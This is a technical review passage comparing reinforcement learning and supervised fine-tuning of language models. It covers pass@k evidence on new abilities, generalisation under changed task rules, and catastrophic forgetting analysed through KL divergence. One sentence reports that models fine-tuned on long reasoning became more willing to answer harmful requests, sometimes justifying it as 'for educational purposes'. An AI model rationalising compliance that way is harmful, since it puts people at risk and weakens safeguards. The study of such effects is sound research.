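If RL can only work with what a model samples, perhaps it never teaches anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing RL-trained models with their starting models, giving each a large number of attempts (k) per problem. If only the RL-trained model could solve a problem after both had made hundreds of attempts, that would be evidence of a new ability.

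Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. On held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, 450 steps of GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on one attempt (pass@1) from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 69.1% to 63.9%. The same pattern held in code and visual reasoning. On AIME24, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

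AIME answers are whole numbers, so lucky guesses could inflate such figures. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-mathematics problems that the starting model solved, at least one sample had a valid chain of thought. They also found that the RL model's responses were fairly probable under the starting model, but checked only two problems.

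SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, known as distillation, did better on this measure. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns, whereas RL makes existing ones more reliable. However, the comparison is uneven because DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples, far more than the 2,000 problems in Yue and colleagues' own RL runs.

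A user may mostly want a model to solve problems more reliably. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, called pass@k, is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 90%, pass@1 on that problem rises by 89 points and pass@256 by only 8.

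Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* to argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. RL typically draws about eight samples per problem. If even one is correct, the problem's pass@256 is probably already close to 100%. Further training on that problem can't help by this measure, but it still narrows the model's range of answers. In their run, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

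Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the starting model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight samples had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO gets no signal from such problems, so they used a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, and the gain came entirely from negative examples. But 256 failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

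### Building solutions from smaller steps

It is easier to tell whether RL has built a new procedure when we know exactly what the model learned beforehand. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They tested whether the model could reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens.

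At the two hardest levels, the pre-trained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a".

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the model's successes, improved faster at first and then stalled. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so an answer could succeed despite containing an invalid rewrite. Suppose four of eight samples succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Rejection sampling reinforces the rewrite because it appears in half the answers used for training. GRPO discourages it because its update depends on the difference between the rewrite's frequency in successes (50%) and in failures (75%). Abdulsalam and colleagues found that both methods produced many shortcuts,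 but most of those from rejection sampling were invalid.

They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after SFT on examples that removed one gate at a time. The SFT model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the token limit, but hardly any of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also used one kind of shortcut that neither the demonstrations nor the RL problems had required.

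This is the clearest evidence that RL can do more than reweight complete solutions. But the problems were hard because of a token limit, and with more tokens the starting model could presumably have solved many of them one step at a time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) warns that ordinary benchmark scores combine finishing in time, answering reliably and solving new problems. It counts a problem as new only if the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Such gains were rare even under this definition, which is generous because a ninth attempt might succeed.

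Other results suggest that the answer depends on the length of training and on how much the starting model can already do:

- In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short RL run fixed 29 school-mathematics problems, and the starting model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.
- *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on RL without SFT in a trillion-parameter model, describes a rise in pass@1024 early in training, followed by a plateau while pass@1 kept climbing.
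- *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, the RL model solved 96.3% of the problems and the SFT model it started from solved 85.7%. RL alone solved 33 problems, and SFT alone solved one.
- In *KARL* (2026), which trains search agents, the RL model did better with two attempts than its starting model did with 16. But Yue and colleagues often saw starting models catch up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 is too few to settle the matter.

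*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, gives a similar account of the dispute, in which RL sharpens a model on tasks where it already succeeds and may add new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. This seems about right, and it means that SFT partly determines what the model can learn from RL.

### Selecting and improving strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled both stages in *Select and Improve*. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols, so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct couldn't rely on familiar sums. In half the problems, the model had to find the result of several operations on a given starting number. In the other half, it had to find the starting number from the result. A solution could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards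 from the result, which suits the second.

They fine-tuned the model on problems of two to five steps, with forward solutions only, backward solutions only, or a random mixture. RL followed, on problems that were either equally long or longer. These are the success rates on problems of six to nine steps:

| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
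| SFT, then RL on 2–5 steps | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| SFT, then RL on 6–9 steps | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

After SFT, the model trained on a mixture of the two strategies picked between them at random. RL on the longer problems then taught it to match the strategy to the problem within about 40 steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and it accounts for most of the gain. The models that had seen only one strategy never discovered the other.

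RL also made a known strategy work on longer problems, though more slowly. The backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suit working backwards, and stayed at about 12% on the rest. The improvement required RL problems harder than those in SFT. When the RL problems were the same length as the SFT problems, both single-strategy models got slightly worse.

On this evidence, SFT data should cover varied strategies, even ones that look redundant, and RL problems should be harder than the demonstrations. A dataset cleaned up to show one standard method per problem could leave RL with no alternatives to reinforce. The experiments cover one small model and a few hundred RL steps, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would produce new strategies.

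They also asked the model to chain several problems, using each answer in the next problem. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five when SFT had included chains of two, but didn't improve chaining at all when SFT had covered only the separate problems. This conflicts with an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which RL did teach a model to combine separate skills. Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest that the model there may already have learned ways of combining skills in pre-training. In their own string-rewriting task, where they controlled the pre-training data, RL learned to merge steps only if the data often showed several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps wasn't enough.

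## Whether supervised fine-tuning generalises worse

A model that has learned a task may still fail when the task changes slightly. Many researchers believe, largely because of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), that this happens more often after SFT than after RL. Later experiments complicate the claim, because the early comparisons often gave SFT narrower data, shorter training or fewer responses.

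### Changing the rules of a task

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that handles text and images. In their card game, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of these face cards.

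The other task was to follow directions through city streets. During training, the model turned by naming a compass direction such as "northeast", but in the test it had to use relative directions such as "left" or "slightly right". The prompt always included the current rule.

Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already been through some SFT. One copy then received more SFT and the other RL, with equal compute. The card scores below are the share of hands solved within the allowed attempts, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

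| Task under the changed rule | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changes in appearance had similar effects. The initial model solved 23.6% of hands with red suits. Training it on black suits raised this to 41.2% with RL and lowered it to 13.7% with SFT. Training on routes in New York raised the success rate on 18 routes around the world from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and lowered it to 11.1% with SFT.

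Under the changed rules, most of the difference between RL and SFT came from SFT making the model worse. In the text version of the card game, RL raised the score by 3.5 points and SFT lowered it by 8.1. The navigation score of 1.3% is also suspiciously low, because random choices among the six possible moves (four turns, going forward and stopping) would have been right about one time in six. The model was probably still following the old rule.

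Chu and colleagues blame SFT itself rather than the data. They repeated the SFT run on more varied examples, including failed attempts and a checker's replies, and performance under the changed rule still fell. But the rule in the prompt was the same in all these examples. RL also benefited from letting the model try again after a wrong answer. It improved the model's score under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts and by 0.48 points with one.

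The result also depends on when SFT stops. An early draft by Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, tracked performance on the same card game through SFT and then RL. Llama's score under the changed rule peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT and recovered to 15.4% after RL. Stopping SFT early therefore beat the full SFT run followed by RL, although the early checkpoint was chosen using this same score. Qwen2.5-7B's score changed less, falling from 19.7% to 17.1% and returning to 19.7%. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restores what prolonged SFT has damaged.

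### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested generalisation on ordinary benchmarks. Among more than 20 open models trained for reasoning, those trained with RL transferred their gains in mathematics to other tasks more reliably than those trained with SFT. The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B or GRPO with a reward for the right final answer.

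| Average over four benchmarks | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints RL's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

SFT's apparent transfer to other reasoning tasks comes almost entirely from ACPBench, a planning benchmark on which the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, SFT lowered the score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while RL raised it to 40.6%.

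The largest difference was on tasks that need little reasoning. SFT lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 69.2% to 42.3%. Some of this drop looks like overthinking. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The drop is also partly a loss of earlier abilities, which is a separate problem from failing to generalise.

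Some of the decline may not reflect a loss of ability. On HaluEval, where the model judges whether an answer contains made-up information, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so the SFT model probably failed to give answers the scoring program could read.

### Prompts that never vary

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse under changed rules and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the demonstrations gave only the answer. The test renamed the moves, for example to the letters A to D.

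After this training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones. Lin and colleagues then gave it prompts with new names but counted only answers using the old names as correct, and the model scored 93%. It had learned to solve the puzzle while ignoring the names given in the prompt, which had never changed during training.

The remedy was to vary that part. Each training example used four random words for the moves and explained what they meant. For the card game, the training prompts gave the face cards various values, none above 10. In other runs, the demonstrations included a chain of thought. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

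| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, moves renamed A–D | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, face cards worth 11–13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 9% | 78% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, chain of thought | 100% | 73% | 28% | 95% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 97% | 40% | 96% | 89% | 29% |
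| Short SFT, then RL | 90% | 76% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but hardly helped on the card rule that Chu and colleagues tested. That rule requires sums with numbers above 10, which the model had never practised. With a chain of thought, the model could work through these sums step by step, and it scored 86% even without varied prompts. So the card test measures arithmetic as well as attention to the prompt.

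SFT with both changes beat RL on every test in the table, but the comparison has weaknesses. With Llama-3.1-8B, RL reached only 43% on the original Sokoban task, so that run may have gone badly. RL did better with Llama on five cards, at 37% against 23%. For each method, Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which favours methods whose scores peak and then fall. The chains of thought also came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had trained with RL on each task, so SFT was copying reasoning that RL had already improved.

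Another experiment used fixed prompts and added a penalty for moving the model's parameters away from their starting values. With a strong penalty, Llama's success rate on Sokoban with numbered moves rose from 0% to 62%, while its success rate on the original task fell from 92% to 77%. Changing the training objective can therefore also reduce the damage from narrow data, although varied prompts worked better.

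### Training for longer

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier comparisons had stopped SFT too soon. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, verified chains of thought from Qwen3-32B. Huan and colleagues had used the same starting model and teacher in their controlled comparison.

After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. When training was extended to eight passes, performance on several unfamiliar benchmarks first dipped, then recovered and ended above its starting level. Scores rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval.

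This seems to have happened because the model copied the length of the demonstrations before it learned to use the extra reasoning. Early in training, its responses became very long, and it kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, the responses became shorter, and correct ones contained more checking.

More training steps alone don't explain the improvement. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%, even though both runs used 640 updates with batches of 32. Another model's long reasoning may be hard to learn in one pass. Overfitting became severe only when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, held it constant throughout training and trained for 16 passes.

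Stopping early doesn't explain all of the earlier results. After one pass over the 20,000 examples, their model scored 75.2% on HaluEval, while Huan and colleagues reported 2.3%. The gap seems more likely to come from how the two groups ran or scored the test than from a difference in ability.

The choice of data mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base after SFT on four datasets:

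| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same answers without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

SFT on NuminaMath, which was also the weak baseline in several tests of reweighted losses, made the model worse on all four benchmarks. SFT on Countdown, a number game much like the card game above, improved performance in science and programming, presumably because the demonstrations showed how to try an approach, check it and go back.

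The gains varied by model. On LiveCodeBench, training on mathematics with long reasoning added 17.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model but only 1.9 for Qwen3-8B. Weaker models tended to write longer responses with little or no gain in accuracy. Long reasoning can also carry over to other tasks in unwanted ways. After the training, models were more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

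These results compare the model before and after SFT, so they don't show that SFT generalises as well as RL. Still, the gains are larger than those Huan and colleagues found from RL with the same starting model. SFT gained 19 points on GPQA-Diamond, against 15 for RL, and 18 on LiveCodeBench, against 11. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different training problems and test settings.

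### Matching the number of responses

Even when SFT and RL use the same problems, RL can train on more text. GRPO might sample eight responses to each problem, while an SFT dataset typically contains one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters.

RL on about 17,400 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the other benchmarks.

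Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT dataset in two steps. They first gave SFT as many correct responses to each problem as the model had found during RL, or about 39,600 in total. This nearly closed the gap. They then added about 98,600 wrong responses, so that the total of about 138,000 matched everything RL had used. SFT now did as well as RL, provided that the text came from the right model:

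| Who wrote the SFT responses | One correct response per problem | All 138,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| The best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best large mixture contained 90% text from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. It scored 44.4, against 43.8 for RL. This can fairly be called a tie, since each score has a standard error of about 0.4, which doesn't include variation between training runs. When the starting model was Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and RL also tied, at 42.6 and 42.5.

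A larger budget helped much less with outside text. Training on nearly nine times as many responses from Qwen3-14B raised the average by only 1.8 points. However, SFT made one pass through the data, at a fifth of the learning rate that Ren and colleagues used, so some of the runs on outside text may have stopped during the dip.

More compute doesn't explain the gain from the larger dataset. When Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of responses to use a similar amount of compute, the model did worse than with the full set. This seems to conflict with the finding that repetition beats a single pass. One possible reason, which neither group tested, is that text from a closely related model is easy to learn, so repeating it adds little and new responses are more useful.

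Answer-formatting problems could again explain much of the gap. With one response per problem, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's text scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would score at least about 10%. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for more than 70% of the difference between that model and the RL model. On the other ten benchmarks, the average was 37.5 before training, 41.7 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's text, 43.2 after SFT on the RL-trained model's text and 44.7 after RL. RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's text is three points on these ten benchmarks, compared with nine on all twelve.

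Surprisingly, the wrong responses did no harm. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of them with new correct ones, the average fell from 43.7 to 43.4. Another model judged the intermediate reasoning in most of the wrong responses to be correct or mostly correct, so those responses may still have shown useful methods.

Their own explanation is that larger datasets include more of the rare ways of solving problems. Using a language model to label the methods, they counted 101 in the RL-trained model's dataset with one response per problem and 132 with eight. But they counted only methods that appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times the size would cover more methods almost automatically. Better support comes from a separate test, in which leaving rare methods out of the training data reduced the number of correct MMLU-Pro responses using such methods from 108 to 40.

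RL may also generalise better because of the problems it learns from. GRPO learns only from problems where some sampled answers are right and others wrong, so it concentrates on those of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes part of RL's advantage to this filtering. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, dropping the problems that RL never solved also improved SFT's performance outside mathematics, even though it left only about 10,000 examples.

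### How much credit SFT deserves

The best SFT data in that comparison came mostly from a model that had already been trained with RL. SFT copied behaviour that RL had produced, and anyone repeating the recipe would have to run RL first, so the result doesn't show that SFT could have replaced RL.

It does show that training with the SFT loss can pass on behaviour that generalises. Foster and colleagues' theory of imitation gives some reason to expect this, because the student and the expert had the same architecture and started from the same parameters. But the theory covers only problems like those in training, so it doesn't guarantee the matching scores on other subjects.

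Much of the original gap in generalisation comes from the training data. A model trained with SFT on fixed prompts learned to ignore the names of the moves, but it learned to read them when the same loss was used with varied prompts. Including reasoning in the demonstrations helped on harder problems. Training length and the number of responses also explain part of the gap, although their effects depend on who wrote the training text.

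Chu and colleagues trained models on a single rule using either SFT or RL, and only SFT performance collapsed when the rule changed. RL appears to generalise better from narrow data. This could be because it uses grades or because the model trains on its own text. Existing comparisons usually change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which is responsible.

Four runs from the same starting model could separate these causes:

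1. Ordinary RL, with every sampled response saved.
2. SFT on the correct responses saved from the RL run.
3. SFT on correct responses that the model in training samples afresh as it learns, matched in number to those in run 2.
4. SFT on the same number of correct responses from an outside model.

A difference between runs 4 and 2 would come from the source of the text. Comparing runs 2 and 3 would show whether the current model has to write the text itself. If RL still beat run 3, the likely reason would be that RL uses negative grades and gives different successes different weights. All four runs would need varied prompts, several random seeds and a separate count of answers that the scoring program couldn't parse.

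## Why supervised fine-tuning on outside text causes more forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. They measure it by comparing the model's scores on unrelated tasks before and after the training.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, did this for SFT and RL with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The new task was following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game Countdown. SFT used correct answers written by a larger Llama model, and RL used GRPO. The other tasks included mathematics and two safety tests. All changes are in percentage points:

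| Model and new task | SFT, new task | SFT, other tasks | RL, new task | RL, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

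### Forward and reverse KL

This result is surprising because the usual account of the two objectives predicts the opposite. SFT minimises the forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where the demonstrator's distribution over responses, $\pi_D$, comes first. It does so because the average SFT loss differs from this KL only by the entropy of the demonstrations.

RL with a KL penalty maximises

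$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is the starting model with each response reweighted by its reward, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward, the $\pi_0$ terms cancel:

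$$J = -\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

RL therefore minimises the KL divergence with the model first, or reverse KL.

The order matters when the target has two peaks. Suppose good answers to a prompt are either formulas or plain sentences, and a blend of the two is garbled. The target puts 49.5% on formulas, 49.5% on sentences and 1% on garbled blends. Compare two imperfect models:

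| Model | Formula | Garbled | Sentence | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out model, even though a third of its answers are garbled, because the concentrated one almost never writes sentences. Reverse KL favours the concentrated model, because nearly everything it writes is good. Researchers call these tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking.

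If one peak represents a model's old abilities and the other represents the new task, a mode-covering method like SFT should keep both peaks, while a mode-seeking method like RL might abandon the old one. By this reasoning, SFT should forget less than RL.

One weakness in this argument is that forward KL covers only what is in the data, and demonstrations of a new task contain few examples of the old abilities. RL's target $\pi^*$, by contrast, is built from the starting model.

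Chen and colleagues also show by simulation that the prediction depends on the shape of the learner's distribution. They placed an old peak and a new peak on a number line and trained the learner until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner with a single bell curve had to move away from the old peak to reach the new one. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL, as the textbook intuition predicts.

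They then gave the learner two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one three units from the new peak. Forward KL moved probability away from the old peak to cover the new one, and the overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the old curve largely intact. A language model can already produce many kinds of text, so the two-curve learner is probably the better comparison. But when the spare curve started four to six units away, the learner began to forget under reverse KL as well. RL's advantage in this picture depends on the model already being able to do something close to the new task.

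### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. The RL runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

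They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics.

ParityMNIST is a toy task for testing possible causes with little compute. A small network sees a handwritten digit and is right if it names any digit of the same parity, so any even digit is a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Forgetting was measured on an older task, recognising pictures of clothes. RL rewarded any correct answer, while SFT used one arbitrary labelling, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

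The best predictor of forgetting was $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, the divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and models trained with RL and with SFT on two sets of labels all fell on the same curve. The KL divergence in the reverse direction had an $R^2$ of 0.93, while measures of how far the network's weights or internal activations had moved had values between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, the KL curve had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

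If forgetting depends on distance from the starting network, SFT on labels close to that network's own answers should cause little of it. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which always-correct labels were closest to those answers. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. At least in the toy task, then, the SFT loss did not cause the forgetting.

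### Own text or negative examples

RL differs from SFT both in training on the model's own text and in learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two with four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Outside text | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE weights correct samples by 1 and wrong ones by 0, so it is equivalent to SFT on correct answers freshly sampled from the model itself. SimPO trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to wrong answers written by another model.

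1–0 REINFORCE retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from on-policy text rather than negative examples. This experiment covered only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, but Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different tests. Removing GRPO's KL penalty hardly changed forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. REINFORCE without an advantage estimate also forgot little in most cases, but it often learned much less, which itself tends to reduce forgetting.

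Both groups were disputing *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025). That paper trained models on several tasks in a row and found the same gap. Scores on earlier tasks fell 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO, but the paper attributed the gap to the way RL computes advantages.

Training a model on its own text keeps it close to where it started because RL can only reweight answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers the pens question with "Altogether you pay 9 euros" 30% of the time, with the demonstration's sentence 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, RL's target becomes the starting model with the wrong answers removed, so the first wording has a probability of 75% and the second 25%. This is the closest always-correct distribution to the starting model, at a distance $\text{KL}(\pi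 \,\|\, \pi_0)$ of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$. SFT pushes the model towards writing the demonstration's sentence every time, which is also always correct but is at a distance of $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to this closest solution. The proof requires a convex family of policies, which neural networks generally do not form, and it uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting.

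### How a preferred wording could cause errors

It is less clear why moving further on the new task should damage old ones. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible mechanism in a very simple classifier. For example, a model might be able to answer "yes" or "yeah", and "no" or "nope". Its teacher is always right, but always writes "yeah" for yes and uses "no" and "nope" equally often.

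SFT raises the score of "yeah" relative to "yes". Because all prompts share the same weights, the change also affects old prompts that resemble the new task's average prompt. If the right answer to one of those old prompts is "no", "yeah" may now get the highest score. RL rewards "yes" and "yeah" equally, so a model that starts out equally likely to use either stays that way. Liang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, SFT introduces errors on an old task the model had mastered, even though every demonstration was correct, while RL introduces none. Real language models start with stylistic preferences, and their internal features change during training, so the proof shows only that this mechanism is possible.

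The link between KL and forgetting is also weaker in language models than in the toy task. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their runs. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, SFT on outside text moved the model further than SFT on its own initial answers (a KL of 48 against 39), but scores on other tasks fell less (28.9 points against 34.6). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which studied Qwen2.5-3B's internal circuits, also finds that KL alone doesn't fully predict forgetting. KL seems to distinguish RL from SFT well but to be a poor guide to which SFT runs forget more.

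### The learning rate

The most serious challenge to these comparisons comes from Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They reran four of Chen and colleagues' experiments with the same outside demonstrations, but also tried SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. (They left out Countdown because its released demonstrations contain no reasoning, which may also explain SFT's weak gains on it.) Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks:

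| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, a 33-point loss disappeared when the learning rate fell from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and the batch size from 128 to 16, and the model also learned more of the new task. The original paper lists $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for its larger models, but Joshi and colleagues took $5 \times 10^{-5}$ from its released training script. The GRPO runs used $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the original comparison may have used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL.

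GRPO still retained more in both experiments with the smaller model. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate for SFT on a model's own initial answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

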